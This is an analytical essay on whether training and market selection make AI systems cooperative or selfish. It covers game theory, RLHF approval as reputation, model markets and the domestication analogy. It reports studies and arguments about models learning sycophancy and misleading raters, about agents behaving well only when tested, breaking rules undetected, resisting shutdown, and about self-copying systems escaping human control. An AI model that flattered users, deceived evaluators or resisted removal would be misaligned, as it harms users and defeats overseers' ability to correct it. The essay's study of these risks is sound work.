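Many agents cooperated once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best. Cooperation was especially common in large populations with frequent replacement. The inner algorithm still gave no weight to future rewards, but a learner that had cooperated in the previous step was likely to score well in the next comparison, and the outer loop copied its parameters. Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now was probably cooperating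 a step ago, and so is collecting the benefit. In a separate test, Q-learning without an outer loop also cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, apparently through a similar correlation.

The effect mostly disappeared when learners were rotated through different copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next to arrive. A population of ten learners still cooperated in up to 20 percent of steps with replacement at every step.

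The experiment shows that w need not be zero across episodes if a second process selects among learners over a longer period. The experiment is weaker evidence for reciprocity, because the agent's only partner is itself. The leaked incentive may also reward something other than good treatment. In a toy news recommender from the same paper, users could lose interest and leave, but the outer loop selected for accuracy in predicting clicks. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also produced larger changes in users' interests and faster changes in who used the service. Typically, the user base ended up with only one type of user. Losing users did not penalize the learner, since accuracy could rise when hard-to-predict users left.

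Developers could reward each conversation according to whether the user later comes back. If a deceived user stayed away, the conversation containing the deception would then earn a lower reward. But Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback may improve its score by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. A model rewarded for return visits might similarly learn to make users dependent on it.

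### Reciprocity in language models

Language models can play reciprocal strategies without special training. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other, and after each of five phases, copies of higher-scoring agents could replace lower-scoring ones. Before each move, the models received the payoffs, the chance that the game would end after that round, their history with the current opponent, and an instruction to maximise their total score.

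The two more advanced models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, both since superseded.

| Chance of ending after each round | w | Thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI model's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | above both | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | above both | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | below both | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the thresholds well. It cooperated often when w was 0.90 and almost never when w was 0.25. In a random sample of 148 of its explanations from the tournament with w at 0.25, 146 mentioned how long the game might last. The OpenAI model cooperated slightly more when w was 0.25, and it disappeared from that tournament's population by the third phase. The tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a strategy that opens by defecting and then copies its opponent. When w was 0.90,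 the OpenAI model grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so these results may partly reflect chance. Their selection rule also hides small differences in score because it rounds to whole copies. A strategy with two copies has to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third. This may help explain why the population did not change in the 25 percent tournament with the advanced models. The thresholds are also an imperfect guide because the field included an agent that moved at random and another that alternated between cooperating and defecting, and defecting is the best response to both whatever the value of w.

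The tournaments show that the models reciprocate at test time, but not that training selected for reciprocity. Selection changed how many copies of each model took part, but each model's parameters stayed the same throughout. The models' strategies came from earlier training. They may have learned them from human writing about cooperation, from later training by their developers, or both. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning about each game rather than reciting known strategies, but even if they were, that would not explain where their inclination to cooperate came from.

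With w at 0.25, the OpenAI model cooperated even though this was not the best strategy for its own score. Its explanations suggest that it may have misjudged how to maximise that score, rather than having a prosocial disposition that gave weight to the other player's. In one, it noted the 75 percent chance of the game ending but still chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust" if the game went on. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the model's cooperation as unconditional, but it retaliated in five cases when a game continued after an opponent had exploited it.

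Reinforcement learning on the same games would probably have changed the model itself. At w = 0.25, steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner earns 4 points, and permanent defection earns about 5.3. Training the model on its total score would therefore make defection more likely, whether its cooperation came from a mistake or from concern for its partner.

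## Is a human rater's approval a form of reputation?

Indirect reciprocity may explain why people help someone they will never meet again, which direct reciprocity does not, because third parties learn of the help and treat the helper better. A traveller who shares food with a stranger might get a meal in the next village because news of it arrived first. Human-feedback training is somewhat similar, since people who have no other dealings with a model judge its conduct, and their judgement affects what it becomes. If raters' approval works as reputation does, the third premise of the argument from missing social selection is false for the many assistants trained this way.

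### How reputation can sustain help

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated players who meet in random pairs. One player, the donor, can give up c points to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit of b points. Each player's image score starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Each player has a fixed threshold and helps only recipients whose score reaches it. At the end of a generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their points, and the offspring inherit the threshold but not the score.

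In one run, 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1 averaged 2.5 interactions each, so almost nobody met the same partner twice. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0, which meant helping newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Players who helped everyone did as well as those who discriminated, so they could become more common by chance until there were enough of them for defectors to exploit.

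A simpler version of the model shows when reputation is strong enough. A player's image is now either good or bad and depends only on the player's last act as a donor. Other players know this image with probability q and give strangers the benefit of the doubt. In each round a player is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient, so on average one turn as recipient falls between two turns as donor. If everyone else discriminates, a single refusal saves c and loses b with probability q. Helping therefore pays in the long run when qb > c, or

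q > c/b

With c = 1 and b = 3, the probability q that a player knows a stranger's reputation must exceed one third. Nowak and Sigmund note that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with acquaintance in place of relatedness. The game must also last long enough for a bad reputation to matter, so the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 2 when everyone's reputation is known and 11 when q is 0.4.

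Reputations are harder to know in a large group. In another simulation, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each interaction. Cooperative strategies averaged 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100.

This kind of selection does not necessarily favour concern for others. Nowak and Sigmund also let players consider their own scores. When everyone could see all the scores, players using the most common strategy helped only while their own score was below 1, because a higher score brought no further gain. Reputation can thus produce players who do just enough to look good. People may have evolved a deeper concern for others, but the model does not show this.

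### Which acts earn a good name

Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a known defector loses a point, just as the defector did, so punishing defectors damages the player's own reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the rule as evolutionarily unstable, meaning players who follow it cannot reliably keep out rare newcomers who behave differently.

Better norms also consider whom the donor refused to help. The best known are the "leading eight". *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) characterises them by four principles. Good donors stay good by helping good recipients. Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse to help a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can become good by helping a good recipient.

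Glynatsi and colleagues also calculate that a good reputation brings a donor one extra benefit b in the long run, if observers ignore the donor's own past and everyone helps only good recipients. When observers misjudge a donor with probability μ, the donor gains from helping a good recipient only if (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the donor no longer gains from helping once observers get a third of their judgements wrong.

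The choice of norm strongly affects cooperation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compared norms in a simulated population of 100, where helping produced five times what the helper gave up. Members imitated successful strategies and occasionally made mistakes. Under all four norms below, helping a recipient with a good reputation counted as good, and refusing to help one counted as bad.

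| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Interactions in which the donor helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | about 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | about 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | about 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | about 24% |

Stern judging and simple standing both belong to the leading eight. The figures assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. When people formed private opinions, a norm close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still produced a moderate amount. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about anyone who refuses to help that recipient, so one disagreement leads to more. Image scoring avoids this because it doesn't depend on the recipient's reputation.

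### What gossip adds

Gossip is talk about someone who is absent. It tells people about partners they have never met and makes their opinions more alike. Pires and colleagues model it as one person adopting another's opinions. In their model, after each person has done this an average of one time, disagreements fall to about 37 percent of their original level. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* describes gossip as an important way to share such opinions in large groups, where people can observe few interactions directly.

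Gossip also lets people punish a free rider who is too strong or too distant to confront. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes it as a form of punishment with little downside for the gossiper, who still runs a risk if the target finds out who talked. However, *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* notes that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information, and people sometimes have reasons to lie about a rival. *The Reciprocity Gradient* stresses that how to treat a partner and what to tell others about that partner are separate decisions. A group therefore needs some pressure towards honesty in both.

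### How a rater's choice becomes a reward

The reward model learns from raters' choices between two replies, A and B, by giving each reply a score, r. Developers usually relate the scores to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/2. If A scores 1 more than B, it is about 0.73, and if A scores 2 more, about 0.88. Developers adjust the reward model's parameters to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, a well-fitted model will score A about 1 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so a high score means raters would probably prefer a reply to the alternatives, which may all be bad.

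Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on these scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual objective, the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows which replies become more common.

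### Where approval resembles reputation

The two incentives have the same basic form. Suppose a deceptive reply scores c more than an honest one if the rater misses the deception, and being caught lowers its score by b. If the rater catches deception with probability d, honesty scores better on average when db > c, or d > c/b. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, q must meet the same condition. With c = 1 and b = 3, honesty scores better on average if the rater catches more than a third of deceptions.

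Approval even has an advantage over village reputation, because a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons can score any number of replies that no person will ever read. In effect, every interaction has a witness, however large the group. Training runs that use the same reward model also use the same standard, so they avoid the disagreements that undermine stern judging.

The reward model can apply a rater's judgement to new replies only if it can detect the same fault in them. If a medical expert marks down an invented dosage, the reward model may learn to penalise that kind of error, or only the wording of that reply. The same reward model also scores every reply, so its mistakes repeat. A villager who deceives one neighbour may fail with the next, but a policy that learns a type of reply the reward model overrates can get the same undeserved score every time.

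Timing is a more serious difference. In a village, q can rise for years after a deception, as the victim discovers it and tells others. In training, d depends on what the rater notices before choosing. If the rater learns a week later that the preferred reply was false, the discovery doesn't affect the model unless the developer corrects the recorded choice and trains again.

Raters also see little of how a model behaves elsewhere. A person who is honest with experts and bluffs everyone else risks being found out when the two groups talk. A rater usually sees a single prompt and two replies, and cannot tell whether the same model gave someone else a contradictory answer. The reward model combines raters' choices, but only as judgements about kinds of text, and raters don't share what they have noticed about the model itself.

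Raters also have less at stake than Nowak and Sigmund's onlookers. The onlookers are not harmed by a refusal they witness, but they may later have to decide whether to help the person who refused. A paid rater who prefers bad medical advice does not act on it. Users who rate their own conversations may well act on the advice, but they often rate it before they know the result.

A reputation also follows a person into every later encounter, whereas a rater's score applies to a single reply. A low score does not reduce the reward a model can earn on the next prompt, but the resulting update changes the model's parameters. In this respect approval may be the stronger force, since it can alter a disposition directly, while a person with a bad reputation may stay just as selfish. Approval therefore serves much of the same function as reputation for faults that a rater can see in the text, but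 very little of it for hidden faults and for harm that appears later or falls on someone else.

### What approval selects

Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. An early study by Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in assistants trained on human feedback. They also examined raters' comparisons of replies, which Anthropic had released. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and training assistants to score well on models of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

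Shapira and colleagues show how a small bias can grow. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 40 percent of the time and corrects it the rest of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55 of 100 comparisons, its score will be about 0.2 higher. Under the formula for the ideal solution, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 45 percent, β = 5 to about 65 percent, and β = 10 to about 83 percent.

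Training can also reduce sycophancy, according to the same mathematics. If raters prefer corrections on average, mild training makes agreement less common. Stronger training can reverse this, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores may dominate. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, training has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

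The best-documented case in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

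Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' response. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

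The episode supports the view that immediate approval can select for flattery, but it does not isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the new reward. OpenAI's account also suggests that other reward signals can restrain sycophancy. Users' wider experience eventually counted against the model, much as a bad reputation would, but only because the company noticed and acted.

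Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a model affirms what users have done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models said that the user was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

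Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and saw either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the community's judgement. In the second, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of the sycophantic model | Written dispute | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
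| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions straight after the exchange, so it does not show whether people later refused to apologise. Participants did not compare two replies side by side, the way raters usually do, so the 9 percent difference does not show how a reward model would score the replies.

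In the experiments, the other party to the quarrel never rated the advice. In a village, that person could complain to the neighbours about whoever had encouraged the user, so reputation could reflect an opinion that the ratings missed. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Training on users' ratings alone would do little to teach a model to do either.

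Approval can also reward errors that are harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people judged answers to reading questions and programming problems within a few minutes. Human-feedback training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. In the condition above, this means training lowered d, so honesty may meet the threshold at the start of training but no longer meet it at the end.

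### Can later feedback repair the signal?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into the question "which response is better?", because agreement looks like quality and a choice between responses cannot separate the two. On this view, no amount of preference data will remove it. But Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports a weaker conclusion, that more choices from equally biased raters would only reproduce the bias more precisely, while raters who checked the facts and preferred corrections could reverse it.

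Another approach is to ask for the judgement later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failed update, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Hindsight feedback delays the rater's judgement until after they have seen what happened following a reply, or a simulation of what would probably happen. If a rater catches 20 percent of deceptions on first reading and 60 percent after seeing the consequences, only the second figure is above the threshold of 1/3, so honesty would earn the higher reward only with the later judgement.

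This should work best when a bad reply has consequences that are easy to trace, such as a program that crashes or a product that lacks a promised feature. But real consequences may take months to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Other events would add noise, as with month-long episodes. Simulated consequences are faster but only as accurate as the simulation, and a model could learn to give advice that works only in the simulator.

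Users can also remain satisfied with bad advice. Someone who never learns that a friend was right may stay pleased with the assistant that took their side, and Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to return to the sycophantic model. Delayed ratings would not correct this, and could make it worse if dissatisfied users left without giving a rating. A developer could include the other person's view, perhaps by asking raters to judge the reply from that person's position. This would be closer to gossip, although the rater would still not be the person affected.

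Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that does not require waiting. It subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, and they derive the smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. The method therefore does not remove sycophancy the model already had. It also requires a way to identify when a user's belief is false, which is easy when the user has made a calculation error but much harder when the user is giving one side of a quarrel.

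### Which norms would AI judges apply?

Developers can also use language models instead of human raters to judge replies. A model can read more than a person in the same time, but it still has to judge which acts deserve approval. Pires and colleagues tested how 21 models make such judgments. In 43,200 prompts, they described a person who either helped or refused to help someone with a good or bad reputation, and asked whether the first person was now good or bad. They varied the people's names, the wording and the kind of help.

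With one exception, the models generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but some condemned refusing them, as image scoring does, while others accepted it, as simple standing does. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. The verdicts of nearly all the models also varied with the apparent gender and cultural background of the people described, and more strongly with the situation.

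Instructions changed the models' norms, though not always for the better. When Pires and colleagues told models that their verdicts could affect others' choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. That norm performs fairly well when opinions are private but worse than simple standing when they are public. The cooperation estimates assume that everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its verdict, so they don't predict how real people would behave.

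Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three-player games. They first showed mathematically that under the most robust norms in such groups, players help when both partners are good, and a good player withholds help when exactly one partner is bad. They then asked each model to judge every combination of act and reputations 50 times. Given only the basic rules, both models mostly approved of helping and disapproved of refusing, whatever the partners' reputations. After an explanation of the leading eight, or of the need to resist free riders, they accepted more refusals when both partners were bad. When exactly one partner was bad, they still approved of refusing in only a minority of cases.

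These results do not fully match the trend towards simple standing that Pires and colleagues found, but the two studies used different games and prompts. In both studies, the models judged people in simple stories, so they might judge an assistant's replies differently.

Human raters face the same choice of norm. If they consider only which reply helps the user more, they are in effect using image scoring, and an assistant that refuses to help a fraudster will be rated below one that complies. Developers can avoid this by telling raters when a refusal is justified or by adding separate rewards. OpenAI says it considers whether replies are safe and follow its published rules for model behaviour, as well as whether users like them. The developer thus decides which refusals earn approval, whereas a village's norm has to persist among the people who live with its results.

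## Who chooses which AI systems survive, and for what traits?

A good reputation is valuable partly because people can choose whom to live, work and have children with. If they can choose someone else, they do not need to punish a selfish person. Such choices may have favoured kindness among our ancestors. Similarly, developers decide which AI models to copy or retire, and customers decide which ones to use.

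### Choosing a mate

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that mate choice helped shape human moral virtues. On his account, kindness and generosity attracted mates because they were signs of a good parent, or because only someone with energy and resources to spare could act that way. If kind people attracted better mates and had more surviving children, any heritable tendency to be kind would have spread.

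Surveys support the claim that people want kind partners. When David Buss surveyed about 10,000 people in 37 cultures in the 1980s, both sexes ranked kindness and understanding above good looks and earning power. Moore, Wigby and colleagues (*Selflessness is sexy*, 2013) asked 32 women and 35 men to rate members of the opposite sex with and without information about their helping behaviour. Reports of helping made both men and women more desirable as long-term partners. People seem to prefer partners who help over those who enforce rules. Ferguson, Quigley and colleagues (*To help or punish in the face of unfairness*, 2019) gave undergraduates a game in which a bystander to an unfair act could punish the offender, compensate the victim, do both or do nothing. In romantic contexts, men and women preferred mutually beneficial strategies to punishment.

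Fewer studies have examined whether generous people have more mates. Arnocky and colleagues (2017) found that people who were willing to donate money they might win reported more sexual partners. But people may misreport how many partners they have had, and confidence or wealth could make someone both more generous and more attractive. The number of partners is also a poor guide to the number of surviving children, especially where people use contraception. The evidence shows a widespread preference for kindness, but not how strongly that preference affected human evolution.

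### Partner choice as a market

The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein extended this reasoning from mates to partners of every kind. In a biological market, individuals exchange goods or services and compete to be chosen. Small cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish. A large fish with several cleaners in reach can leave one that treats it badly and choose another.

Suppose a partnership is worth v to the person chosen, and being generous in it costs c. If others choose a generous person with probability p and a selfish one with probability s, generosity pays when

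p(v − c) > sv

With v = 4 and c = 1, the generous person does better than the selfish one only if others choose the generous person more than 4/3 times as often. If choosers cannot tell the two apart, they choose both equally often (p = s), and the selfish person does better.

Pat Barclay, a psychologist, has studied how people compete for partners by being more generous than their rivals. In an experiment he ran with Robb Willer, people gave more when an observer could later choose between them. Choosing partners this way could produce people who are generous only while someone is watching.

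Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that partner choice can also explain the sense of fairness. If two people produce 10 units together, and each could find an equally productive partner who would split the product evenly, someone who offers only 3 units will lose the partner, while someone who accepts 3 gives up 2 units that were available elsewhere. Both mistakes leave people worse off, so selection favours those who offer and expect about half. In their view, caring about fairness may be the safest way to keep a reputation for it, because people who only pretend risk being found out.

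### How people choose between models

Developers and users choose between AI models in a process separate from training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies the training objective as the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, and lists replacement by developers and users as another that could matter more in future. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow.

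A model's parameters do not change when customers abandon it, but the developer may retire it and build the next version using the data, methods or parameters of a more popular one. OpenAI made a similar choice when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update and restored an earlier version. Such choices are much coarser than training, which can make thousands of small adjustments in a single run. Eight candidate versions, for example, could cover every combination of three either-or traits, so choosing one could settle those three traits but no others.

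Customers can easily judge a model's price, speed and tone, and often whether its code runs. Developers can also see test scores, complaints and usage records. Neither group can easily see how a model would behave in a rare situation, what undiscovered errors it makes, or why it behaves well. A customer might even prefer an agent that kills another team's job on a shared server to one that waits for the job to finish, because the customer gets the server sooner and the other team bears the loss.

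Baumard and his colleagues' account of fairness requires that both sides can leave a bad deal. The market for models also lacks this condition, because a model cannot leave a customer who asks too much. Since only customers can leave, competition pushes models towards giving them whatever they want rather than towards a fair exchange. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI for usefulness and so make it submissive or sycophantic.

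### What happens to traits nobody pays for?

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens when customers pay for one trait and ignore another. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

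Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money. The other market had no penalty for errors but charged 1 unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word), so an agent lost money if it used more than 100 tokens on an answer. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market, and each replacement received a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a control condition without payments, the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

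| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Average tokens, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. Agents that wrote out less of their working used fewer tokens and made more mistakes. They could not have planned this, because they had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how the market paid them. The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant. If rewording alone tended to improve accuracy, selection in the token market was strong enough to reverse the trend.

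Price competition might erode consideration for others in the same way if checking whether an action would harm someone takes extra tokens. But Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure any such trait. They deliberately chose two traits with a well-known connection, so the experiment cannot show how common such connections are. Real customers would also notice if nine answers in ten were wrong, so the risk is greater for qualities whose loss they would not notice.

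### Does competition favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks, who expects kin selection to turn AI systems against people, also argues that competition between firms will make the most influential systems selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
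- Some variants leave more copies or descendants than others.

AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, none of which requires DNA or biological parents. Developers build many different systems, reuse designs and data from earlier ones, and copy those that succeed.

Hendrycks then argues that selfish variants will win. Suppose one company's agent follows the rule "don't break the law" while a rival's follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The rival's agent has more options and will earn more whenever it can break the law undetected. Other companies must relax their rules or lose business. An agent that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to remove. Hendrycks calls this behaviour selfish because it spreads a system's information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. As companies compete, he expects them to delegate more decisions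 and check fewer of them, until people no longer control which systems spread.

Lewontin's conditions do not settle which traits will spread. George Price's equation makes this clear. If copying is exact, the average value of a trait z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is its average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. Suppose that five of ten systems are docile, and developers make three copies of each docile system and one of each of the others. With z = 1 for docile systems and 0 for the rest, the covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the docile share rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 percent. If developers reverse these numbers, the docile share falls to 25 percent, and both cases satisfy Lewontin's conditions.

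The equation also explains the token market result. Survival there depended only on tokens, but the agents that used fewer tokens were less accurate, so accuracy covaried negatively with the number of copies. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on whether the choices of firms and customers favour selfish systems, either directly or through another trait.

### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They compare it with domestication, in which people control which animals breed. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people have killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, so even ruthless selection can produce docile animals.

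In their view, developers control which AI systems reproduce, much as breeders do with domestic animals. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals and make large, planned changes, whereas natural selection works mostly through small changes passed from parent to offspring. But domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

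Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. Security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation as well as customer choice for the improvement, and acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure.

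The comparison with aviation works best for harms that affect the customer. A plane crash harms the airline's own passengers, but someone who buys an AI agent may benefit when it harms other people. Unless the law makes the buyer or developer pay for that harm, or they care about it themselves, their choices do little to protect those people.

### What the fox experiment achieved

A well-known experiment tested selection for tameness. As *Being a Dog* recounts, the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959 to study how domestication works. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the experiment started in Siberia with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. The experimenters bred only foxes that responded to people in a friendly way, for example by whining and wagging their tails. About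 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females qualified in each generation. Periodic crosses with foxes from other farms limited inbreeding.

Most of the original foxes reacted to human contact with fear, aggression or both, but a few were calmer and more curious. *Human Social Evolution* reports that after several generations the selected foxes engaged willingly with people. They also developed floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, mated more often and less seasonally, and had lower levels of cortisol, a stress hormone.

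Later critics dispute what these changes show about domestication in general. The founders were not wild animals, since breeders had kept their ancestors in captivity for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes* adds that DNA evidence traces the foxes' ancestry to Canada, where fur farmers had kept animals able to breed in captivity. The experiment may therefore have built on tameness that earlier breeders had favoured.

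Critics also question the "domestication syndrome", the idea that tameness brings a standard set of physical changes. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence problematic, partly because the supposed features vary. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared changes to disrupted reproduction instead. These criticisms don't change the main result, that selection made the farm foxes much friendlier towards people.

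The fox-breeding experiment supports the claim that people can produce docility quickly when they test for it directly and control all the breeding. But the test did not measure whether a fox would give up anything for its handler, or how it would treat a person when nobody was there to evaluate it for breeding. Developers who select models for friendly behaviour face the same limitation.

### Can breeders see enough?

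An AI system might also recognise the test and behave well only to pass it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system could do this, but they call the explanation circular because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to produce. They add that evolution could be responsible only if deception and selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them.

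This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary explanation, but even an unselfish system can deceive its testers if failing the test would frustrate one of its aims. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside the separate argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, so their reply does not rule out this kind of deception.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised further objections in a 2026 paper on AI systems that can evolve. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their point that a company may select AI systems for docility while platforms later select them for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. He replies that selection by many breeders is still domestication, and that any resulting harm comes from human aims, as with addictive cigarettes. This answers the claim that selection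 has become blind, but it gives no reason to expect AI systems to care about others, because a platform that selects for engagement may have no use for that trait.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the risk but points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics or embryology.

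The difference in scale weakens that comparison. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure, but a million conversations with customers would contain about 100 of these failures. A breeder may also overlook a rare fault, but one dog can harm only the few people it meets.

Boudry also argues that language models do not deceive in the biological sense, because whether a deployed model deceives anyone does not affect its future copies. This is usually true within a single conversation. Across versions, however, misleading answers that keep customers satisfied could give a developer reason to preserve the model that produces them. He says elsewhere that developers retrain models when they find deception and select against it in later releases, but they can do this only for deception they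 detect.

### When people no longer control the copying

Both sides agree that selection would become much more dangerous if AI systems reproduced without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. Systems that copied themselves and competed for computing power or money would no longer have to meet a developer's or customer's needs. Variants that spread quickly and resisted removal would become more common, whatever their original purpose.

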